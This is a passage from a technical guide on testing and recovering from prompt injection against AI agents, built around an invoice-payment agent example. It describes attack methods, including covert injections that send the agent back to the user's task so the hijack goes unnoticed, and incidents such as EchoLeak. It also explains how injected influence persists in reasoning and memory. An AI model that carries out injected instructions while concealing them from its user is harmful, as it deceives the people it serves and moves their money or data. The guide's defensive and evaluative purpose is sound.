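| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but only one gap is large, at 19 broken cases against 11. The other two gaps are one and two cases, which could easily be chance. The cases are also unusually hard for the defence, because the researchers picked ones in which simple attacks had already worked on the untrained Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*).

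The likely cause is that an attacker rewarded for each success can find one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is finished, and reuse it with different words. Both older tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer satisfied this measure by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

He and colleagues counted strategies instead. They had a language model describe how each injection redirects the agent, leaving out names and account numbers, and used an algorithm to reduce the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks from an unrelated source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

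PIPETTE also produced the largest collection, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so these results show that a collection's size is a poor guide to its value, not that a large collection is harmful in itself. Damianakis and Psounis cite an earlier experiment that supports this, in which training a model on additional machine-generated attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

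A test report can also include many attacks but little variety. Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many test cases against Qwen3.6-35B as AutoPI's sweep of known constructions, but more than 99 per cent of its successes included a claim of authority. Its successes covered 21 of 34 known techniques, compared with 31 for the sweep. A company that reports 5,000 blocked attacks should also report how many techniques those attacks used and the success rate for each technique.

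### How many tries a test needs

Suppose each try against the invoice agent has a 1 per cent chance of success and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

or about 63 per cent.

A test with no successes also leaves more doubt than it may seem to. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tries is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

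(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Even if all 300 attack attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would give an attacker with 100 tries the same 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts, so lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

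Real tries are rarely independent. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6 per cent of the Qwen3.6-35B cases on its first try. If every case had been equally vulnerable and each try independent, it would have broken more than 99 per cent by the ninth. Instead, it had broken 84.1 per cent after 41 tries and 87.4 per cent after 100, because some cases were much harder than others. The formula also doesn't account for attackers who can improve by learning from failed tries.

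For these reasons, a tester should measure the success rate at several numbers of tries instead of calculating it from the single-try rate. Similarly, the 300-try limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and 300 rewordings of one trick are weak evidence of how the agent handles others. Comparing attackers by tries alone can also be unfair, because one PIMiner try took about 24 times as much computation as one AutoPI try, including training.

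### Attacks the user does not notice

The usual success rate also leaves out whether anyone would notice the attack. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divide it into two parts:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A successful attack is overt if the agent's final reply reveals the injected action or its effects, and covert if it reveals neither. In a covert attack, for example, an agent might change a user's password on an attacker's instructions and then report only last month's spending, which the user had asked about.

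Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks on AgentDojo across four models. In 67.7 per cent of the covert cases, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. In 70.9 per cent of the overt cases, it went straight from the attacker's task to its final reply. Their explanation is that the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last.

The researchers tested the explanation by building an attack that also directs the agent back to the user's task. Its covert success rate was 3.8 to 12.0 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack, depending on the model. Adding only the instruction to return to the user's task raised the covert success rate of existing attacks by up to 23.7 points. This is stronger evidence than the pattern in the earlier sessions because the researchers themselves changed the order of events.

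Covert attacks can make usefulness scores misleading. In the PIPETTE tests, a version of Qwen3.6-27B with another defence, SecOPD, completed the user's task in 37 of 40 attacked cases, while the attack succeeded in 12, so the agent did both in at least nine cases. A better score counts only cases where the agent completes the user's task and not the attacker's. The company can also make covert payments easier to spot by building the employee's receipt from the payment tool's log instead of the agent's summary.

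In the competition behind IPI Arena, attackers also aimed to hide their attacks. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model resisted all of them.

### What model developers' own results can show

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish prompt-injection results, but they test against different attackers and under different conditions. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) takes its Claude Fable 5 figures from Anthropic's system card. Damianakis and Psounis cite the Gemini figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4.

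| Model | Attack success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | The same test |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | General adaptive attacker on tool use, 150 attempts |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | The same scenarios, using only forged conversation turns |

The two Claude figures can be compared with each other, as can the two Gemini figures, but comparing Claude with Gemini would mix different tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts. It also matters whether a rate is for a single attempt or for all attempts on a scenario. A rate of 0.41 per cent after 200 attempts would be very low, but if the rate were 0.41 per cent for each attempt, 200 independent attempts would break about 56 per cent of scenarios.

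The Gemini results also show that a general search can miss a model's weakest point. Restricting the attacker to one technique raised its success rate by 24 points, so the risk can be higher than a single adaptive score suggests.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference between channels. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, few direct injections succeeded, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The success rate of direct injections is therefore the wrong measure for judging an agent that reads web pages.

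None of these figures measures Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models need to be tested separately, because a change in training can improve resistance in one channel and weaken it in another. The Fable 5.2 system card has a separate section on prompt injection, which is listed in the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

IPI Arena, which all three companies use, is the best basis for comparing them. Anthropic and Google both replay fixed attacks from its competition. Their scores are comparable if they use the same attacks, number of tries and safeguards, and count the same outcomes as harm. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, count a scenario as broken only when the attack meets every criterion, and the criteria often include hiding the attack from the user. Such a comparison still covers only known attacks.

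### Incidents and the boundaries that failed

Real incidents often involve parts of a product that benchmarks leave out. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, could be exploited just by sending an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a work question, its retrieval system could put the email, which contained hidden instructions, in the same context as confidential files. Copilot would then write an image link with confidential data in its address, and the employee's software would send the data out when it automatically fetched the image.

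Two boundaries failed in EchoLeak. The outsider's email could direct how Copilot used internal files, and Copilot's reply could trigger a network request that nobody had approved. An authoriser that checks only tool calls would have missed the leak, because the request came from displaying an image, which is not a tool call. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

In July 2026 the security firm Zscaler described two live campaigns in which attackers hid instructions for coding agents on malicious websites, according to Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026). When Zscaler tested 26 models, four made payments to accounts the attackers controlled. Text on a website was enough to authorise spending by those four models, a failure that the invoice agent's supplier register guards against. The payments took place in tests, so they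 don't show how many real users lost money.

Another case from that month involved no injected text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. A click starts any of nine built-in tasks, but the extension did not check that the click came from the user. Another extension could forge that click, and if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, Claude would read the data silently. The extension failed to distinguish the user from other software in the browser, so a test that only plants text in web pages would not have found the flaw.

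## Cleaning up after an injection is found

Testing can't rule out every attack, so anyone who runs an agent needs a plan for attacks that succeed. Suppose an employee finds the planted passage on the supplier's page a day after the invoice agent read it. By then the agent has paid the attacker's account, recorded in long-term memory that the supplier has changed banks, and sent a payment report to a second agent that prepares the accounts.

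### The recovery procedure

1. Stop the agent's tools, including those that write to memory, run scheduled jobs or message other agents. Pause the session too, because another model call could trigger compaction and copy the passage into a summary. Save the logs before changing anything, and replace any passwords or access tokens the agent could read.
2. Find the first point at which the text entered. Search the stored requests from every session, because the same text may have arrived earlier through another page or a memory entry.
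3. List everything the model or the server produced after that point.
4. Return to a state from before the passage, and block the source. If the page is still online, the agent may fetch the passage again.
5. Recompute from there with a fresh cache, and let the model write its reasoning, tool calls and replies again.
6. Test the repaired agent against a version that never received the passage, then turn the tools back on.

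The list in step 3 starts with the passage. The investigator adds every output the model produced with the passage in its working state, then every output produced with any of those outputs in the working state, and continues until there is nothing left to add. If a session on Tuesday read the note that the invoice agent saved on Monday, everything that session produced after reading the note goes on the list.

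This rule catches a lot of harmless work, but it misses nothing if the logs are complete. Picking out only suspicious-looking items is riskier. In tests by Dobre and colleagues, altered pictures changed later recommendations even though the attacker's keywords appeared nowhere in the summary.

### What can still carry the influence

Deleting the passage from the history leaves all of the following in place.

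| What remains | How it can affect later steps | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model's replies | They may state the new account as a fact | Generate them again |
| Retained reasoning | It may contain a plan to use the account, in encrypted form | Remove every block written after the passage |
| Tool-call arguments | They may contain the account number | Remove them from the prompt but keep them in the log |
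| Summaries and compaction items | They may present the change as the employee's decision | Discard them whole and compact the clean history again |
| KV cache entries | The server computed them with the passage visible | Discard them |
| Memory entries | They return in later sessions | Restore or rebuild them |
| Files the agent wrote | The agent or a colleague may open them again | Restore earlier versions |
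| Messages to other agents | They enter those agents' contexts and may look trustworthy there | Repeat the whole procedure for each recipient |

An encrypted compaction item has to be deleted even if it is probably harmless, since nobody can read it to check. It may also hold tool descriptions, which according to OpenAI survive repeated automatic compaction. If one of them contained an attacker's text, removing the tool from the visible history would not remove the copy in the encrypted item.

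### Restarting, rolling back or editing in place

| Method | Work to repeat | What it leaves behind in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the employee's request | All of it | Nothing |
| Roll back to a point before the passage | Everything after that point | Nothing, if the point really is early enough |
| Delete the passage and recompute the cache | None of the model's writing | Replies, arguments and summaries that the passage shaped |
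| Tell the model to ignore the passage | None | Everything |

None of these methods repairs memory, files or other agents, which are outside the session.

For the invoice agent, restarting takes little more computation than rolling back, because only 2,000 of the session's 32,100 tokens came before the passage. Suppose the model wrote 6,000 of the 30,000 tokens that followed. After a rollback, the server has to reread up to 24,000 tokens of documents and generate about 6,000 new tokens. A restart adds at most 2,000 tokens to that. Editing in place keeps the model's original 6,000 tokens, which avoids the slowest step because the model generates tokens one at a time. But those tokens are the most likely to repeat the attacker's claim.

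If the passage had arrived after 30,000 tokens of clean work, rolling back would have preserved nearly all of that work. A developer who expects long sessions should therefore save a checkpoint of the conversation, memory and files before each step that reads untrusted text.

OpenAI lets a developer continue from an earlier response by giving its identifier, which creates a new branch without the later turns. The developer still pays for all the input tokens before the branch. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, so a developer who finds an attack after that needs their own copy of the history. Items in a conversation object, OpenAI's record of a session, do not expire after 30 days, so a contaminated conversation can stay in use for months unless the developer replaces it.

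Rolling back the session doesn't undo what the agent has already done outside it. If the agent made a legitimate payment after the checkpoint, it may make the same payment again during the rerun. The payment tool should reject a second payment for the same invoice number, and a person should compare the tool's log with the new session before the agent continues.

### Reasoning tied to earlier text

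If a developer edits a hosted model's conversation history, the provider may remove some of the model's reasoning or refuse the request. On Anthropic's newer models, a block of reasoning is valid only if the system text, tool descriptions and messages before it are unchanged. Anthropic calls this comparison a prefix check. The developer can choose whether a failed check returns an error or makes the server drop the block and continue.

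Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Without the check, a user could change the conversation before an encrypted block and get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The check also stops an investigator from using this method to find out what a suspect block contains.

It applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

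OpenAI has a similar rule. According to its guide *Using GPT-6.2*, from GPT-6.2 onwards the Responses API drops reasoning when earlier history is edited, when the end user or organisation changes, and after some changes of model. The guide warns that losing reasoning can make answers worse and cause the model to use tokens repeating earlier work, so it advises developers to keep the prefix unchanged. That is good advice for ordinary sessions, but a company cleaning up after an attack wants the old reasoning gone, even though answers may get worse.

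These checks guarantee less than a developer might assume. When they apply and the server drops a block, the model can't use that block for its next output. They do not touch the model's visible replies, its tool calls or its stored memories, and they have no means of detecting an injection. There are also several ways for contaminated reasoning to stay in use:

- The developer adds a message telling the model to ignore the passage. Nothing earlier has changed, so every block remains valid.
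- The provider's own context editing clears the supplier's page. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic states that server-side editing never invalidates reasoning, so a block written after reading the page can outlast the page.
- The account is an older one to which the check doesn't apply. The developer can delete the passage, send the later reasoning back and get no error.
- The developer switches to a model that can't read the blocks, then switches back. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning, for example, so the server omits it for that request, but Fable 5.1 can read it again afterwards because the stored messages never changed.

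Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text to also remove every thinking block after the point where the text first appears. This works whether or not the check covers the account. Developers should also look at the response field that lists which blocks the server dropped and which it let through.

OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting controls how much earlier reasoning the model receives. OpenAI recommends setting it to `current_turn` when earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. This can exclude reasoning from a turn that has ended, but it doesn't help if the injected passage arrived during the current turn.

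The company should also take care with encrypted reasoning blocks when it shares its logs, because Anthropic warns that they can contain private information that isn't visible in the transcript. Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can be used only by the account that created them or a linked account. Opus 5.5 is not on that list. A company that sends its records to an outside investigator should remove the blocks from the copy.

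### Telling the model to forget

The quickest response to an injected passage is to tell the model to disregard it. Li and colleagues cite two sets of tests, by Qian and colleagues (2026) and Hu and colleagues (2026), as evidence that this is unreliable. They attribute the unreliability to the instruction arriving after the model has processed the passage and everything that followed. The instruction can compete with the information stored from that processing when the model writes its next output, but it can't rewrite it. In their own tests, a model told to forget a malicious file still chose the attacker's tool in 38 of 100 tasks.

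A longer explanation may not help much, because in Chu's tests correct permissions did little to counter a false approval in the same summary. Telling the model to ignore a particular account number also puts another copy of that number into the context.

OpenAI applies top-level instructions only to the request that contains them, so a warning placed there is lost at the next call unless the developer sends it again. A developer message at the start of the input stays in the chained history. If a chat product gives the user no control over the history, it is better to open a new conversation and delete any memory saved from the old one.

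### Repairing memory

Memory is harder to clean than a session because the agent may have reworded the false claim and combined it with true ones. A search for the attacker's account number would miss an entry saying only that the supplier recently changed banks. If the harness recorded the source of each entry, the investigator can find every entry written after the agent read the page, including facts that a separate model extracted and procedures the agent saved from the completed task.

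The company can then either correct the affected entries or discard them and rebuild from the original records. Chu cites a separate 2026 study comparing memory repair with rereading the record when evidence changes. In the invoice case, the company should rebuild only from records the attacker couldn't write, such as the employee's own messages and the supplier register, because rereading the whole session would bring the false claim back.

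Restoring a backup from before the attack is simpler, but it loses legitimate memories saved since then. The company can review the newer memories one by one, starting with any that mention payments, permissions or contact details.

When editing a single entry, deleting the doubtful sentence is a reasonable default. In Chu's main test of invented restrictions, which used summaries, the agent asked for confirmation in 114 of 148 runs after Chu deleted the doubtful sentence, compared with 119 when neutral filler replaced it and 126 when Chu edited an unrelated sentence. These differences are too small to show that either method works better, but deletion avoids having to invent replacement text.

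Adding a correction next to a false entry is a poor substitute for deleting it, because an agent with a searchable memory might retrieve the false entry and not the correction. The company should keep a copy of the deleted entry as evidence where the agent can't read it.

Repaired entries should also record whose authority they rest on. Chu cites a 2026 benchmark by Zhan and colleagues in which this information sharply reduced unauthorised actions after agents consolidated their memories. For the supplier's bank details, the entry would name the employee who confirmed the account and the date, or refer the agent to the register.

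### Cleaning up the invoice agent

The company suspends the payment tool and pauses both agents. It calls its bank at once, because any chance of recovering the money probably depends on speed. It then searches the logs and finds that the passage first arrived with the supplier's page, just after the 2,000th token, and that no earlier session contained it.

The list of affected material includes the rest of the session, the memory note and the payment report. The accounting agent read the report, so everything it wrote afterwards is on the list too. The company restores both agents' memories from the last backup made before the invoice agent read the page, and discards the accounting agent's draft. It restarts the invoice agent from the employee's original request, with the supplier's page blocked. The harness now takes the payment period from the signed contract and the account number from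 the supplier register.

Before using real money, the company runs a paired test with a dummy payment tool and recorded documents. One arm uses the repaired memory and files, and the other uses a copy of the whole system from before the agent read the page. If the two rendered prompts are identical and the server has computed both from scratch, no trace of the injection remains in the session. The test mainly checks the memory and files, which the agent can bring into the prompt as it works.

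A third arm keeps the contaminated session and memory to confirm that the test can detect their influence. The company should run this arm in the same account and on the same model. In an unlinked Anthropic account, the server could drop the contaminated reasoning without an error, making the attack look weaker than it was. Changing organisations can have the same effect with OpenAI.

Chu used a similar design to test summaries, running each version four times with the same random seeds. Four runs are too few to judge a single case, so Chu compared many cases. In the example of the withdrawn approval for renaming a folder, the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs with the original summary and in none with the false approval removed. But it renamed the folder in all four runs after an edit to an unrelated sentence.

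The company has only one case, so it needs to run it more times. If the contaminated agent pays the attacker 18 per cent of the time, as in the earlier invented example, there is only a 2 per cent chance that it would never do so in 20 runs. If the repaired agent made no wrong payments in 300 runs, the upper limit on its rate of wrong payments would be about 1 per cent.

The company should count wrong payments directly instead of relying on overall similarity between the arms. Li and colleagues define successful erasure as giving each response that is likely in a clean session roughly the same probability it has there. If those responses account for 99 per cent of the total probability, an agent could match on all of them and still pay the attacker in the remaining 1 per cent of runs.

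The test should include the original invoice, a later invoice from the same supplier, and a question about the supplier's bank details in a new session. The last two are the most likely to retrieve a memory the company missed.

Some of the damage is beyond any repair to the agent:

- The payment has left the account. The bank may be able to recall it, but restoring the session can't.
- The attacker keeps any information the agent sent. The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a leaked invoice secret again.
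- People may already have acted on the false report. The company has to contact each of them, because a corrected file doesn't change what they read.
- The original working state may be gone. If the server has discarded the KV cache and the provider never returned readable reasoning, the company may never learn exactly why the agent chose that account.
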